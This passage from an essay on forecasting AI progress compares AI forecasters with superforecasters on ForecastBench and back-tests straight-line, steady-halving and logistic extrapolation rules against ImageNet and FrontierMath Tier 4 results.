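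In another comparison, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes the results as more consistent with a tie than with a lead for AI. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, rejects the claim in *Not So Fast*. It argues that another occasional round of human forecasts would only "reset the clock" on the comparison's basic flaw, and it praises Metaculus for keeping its human benchmarks up to date. The company has a commercial interest in the answer, but the measured gap between AI and humans does depend on when researchers last tested the humans.

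### Scoring steady halving against its rivals

Whether a forecast proves too slow or too fast depends partly on its starting score. Straight-line forecasts from low scores or experts' impressions have mostly been too slow, as with Hanson's estimate of centuries. Straight lines tend to be too fast when they start near the top of the scale. Translated forecast parity around 2028 by extending such a line to its end point, but nobody can check that forecast without newer editing times.

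None of Finnveden's checks, Epoch AI's back-tests or the Forecasting Research Institute's comparisons scores steady halving separately. The ImageNet competition's results allow a small test of it. In the next table, each rule predicts a year's winning error rate from those of the previous two years, except "no change", which uses only the previous year's.

| Rule | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | Average miss |
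|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual error | 6.66% | 3.57% | 2.99% | 2.25% | – |
| No change | 11.74% | 6.66% | 3.57% | 2.99% | 2.4 points |
| Same fall in points (straight line) | 7.06% | 1.58% | 0.48% | 2.41% | 1.3 points |
| Same fraction (steady halving) | 8.39% | 3.78% | 1.91% | 2.50% | 0.8 points |
| Same fall in the odds of error (logistic) | 8.26% | 3.69% | 1.88% | 2.50% | 0.8 points |

Steady halving and the logistic curve predicted equally well, and both clearly beat the straight line, which predicted less than a sixth of the actual error for 2016. The test includes only four predictions on one benchmark, and they start from an error of 16%, where steady halving and the logistic curve are already similar.

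The order changes on FrontierMath Tier 4, which started with an error of 95%. The error fell to 52% in the first ten months. From that fall, steady halving predicts an error of 41% four months later, the straight line 35% and the logistic curve 26%. The actual error was 2.4%, so all three were far too slow, and steady halving was the slowest. Faulty problems may account for much of the miss. If 42% of the original problems had been impossible, steady halving would have predicted 9% and the logistic curve 4%, and the straight line would have reached zero within the four months.
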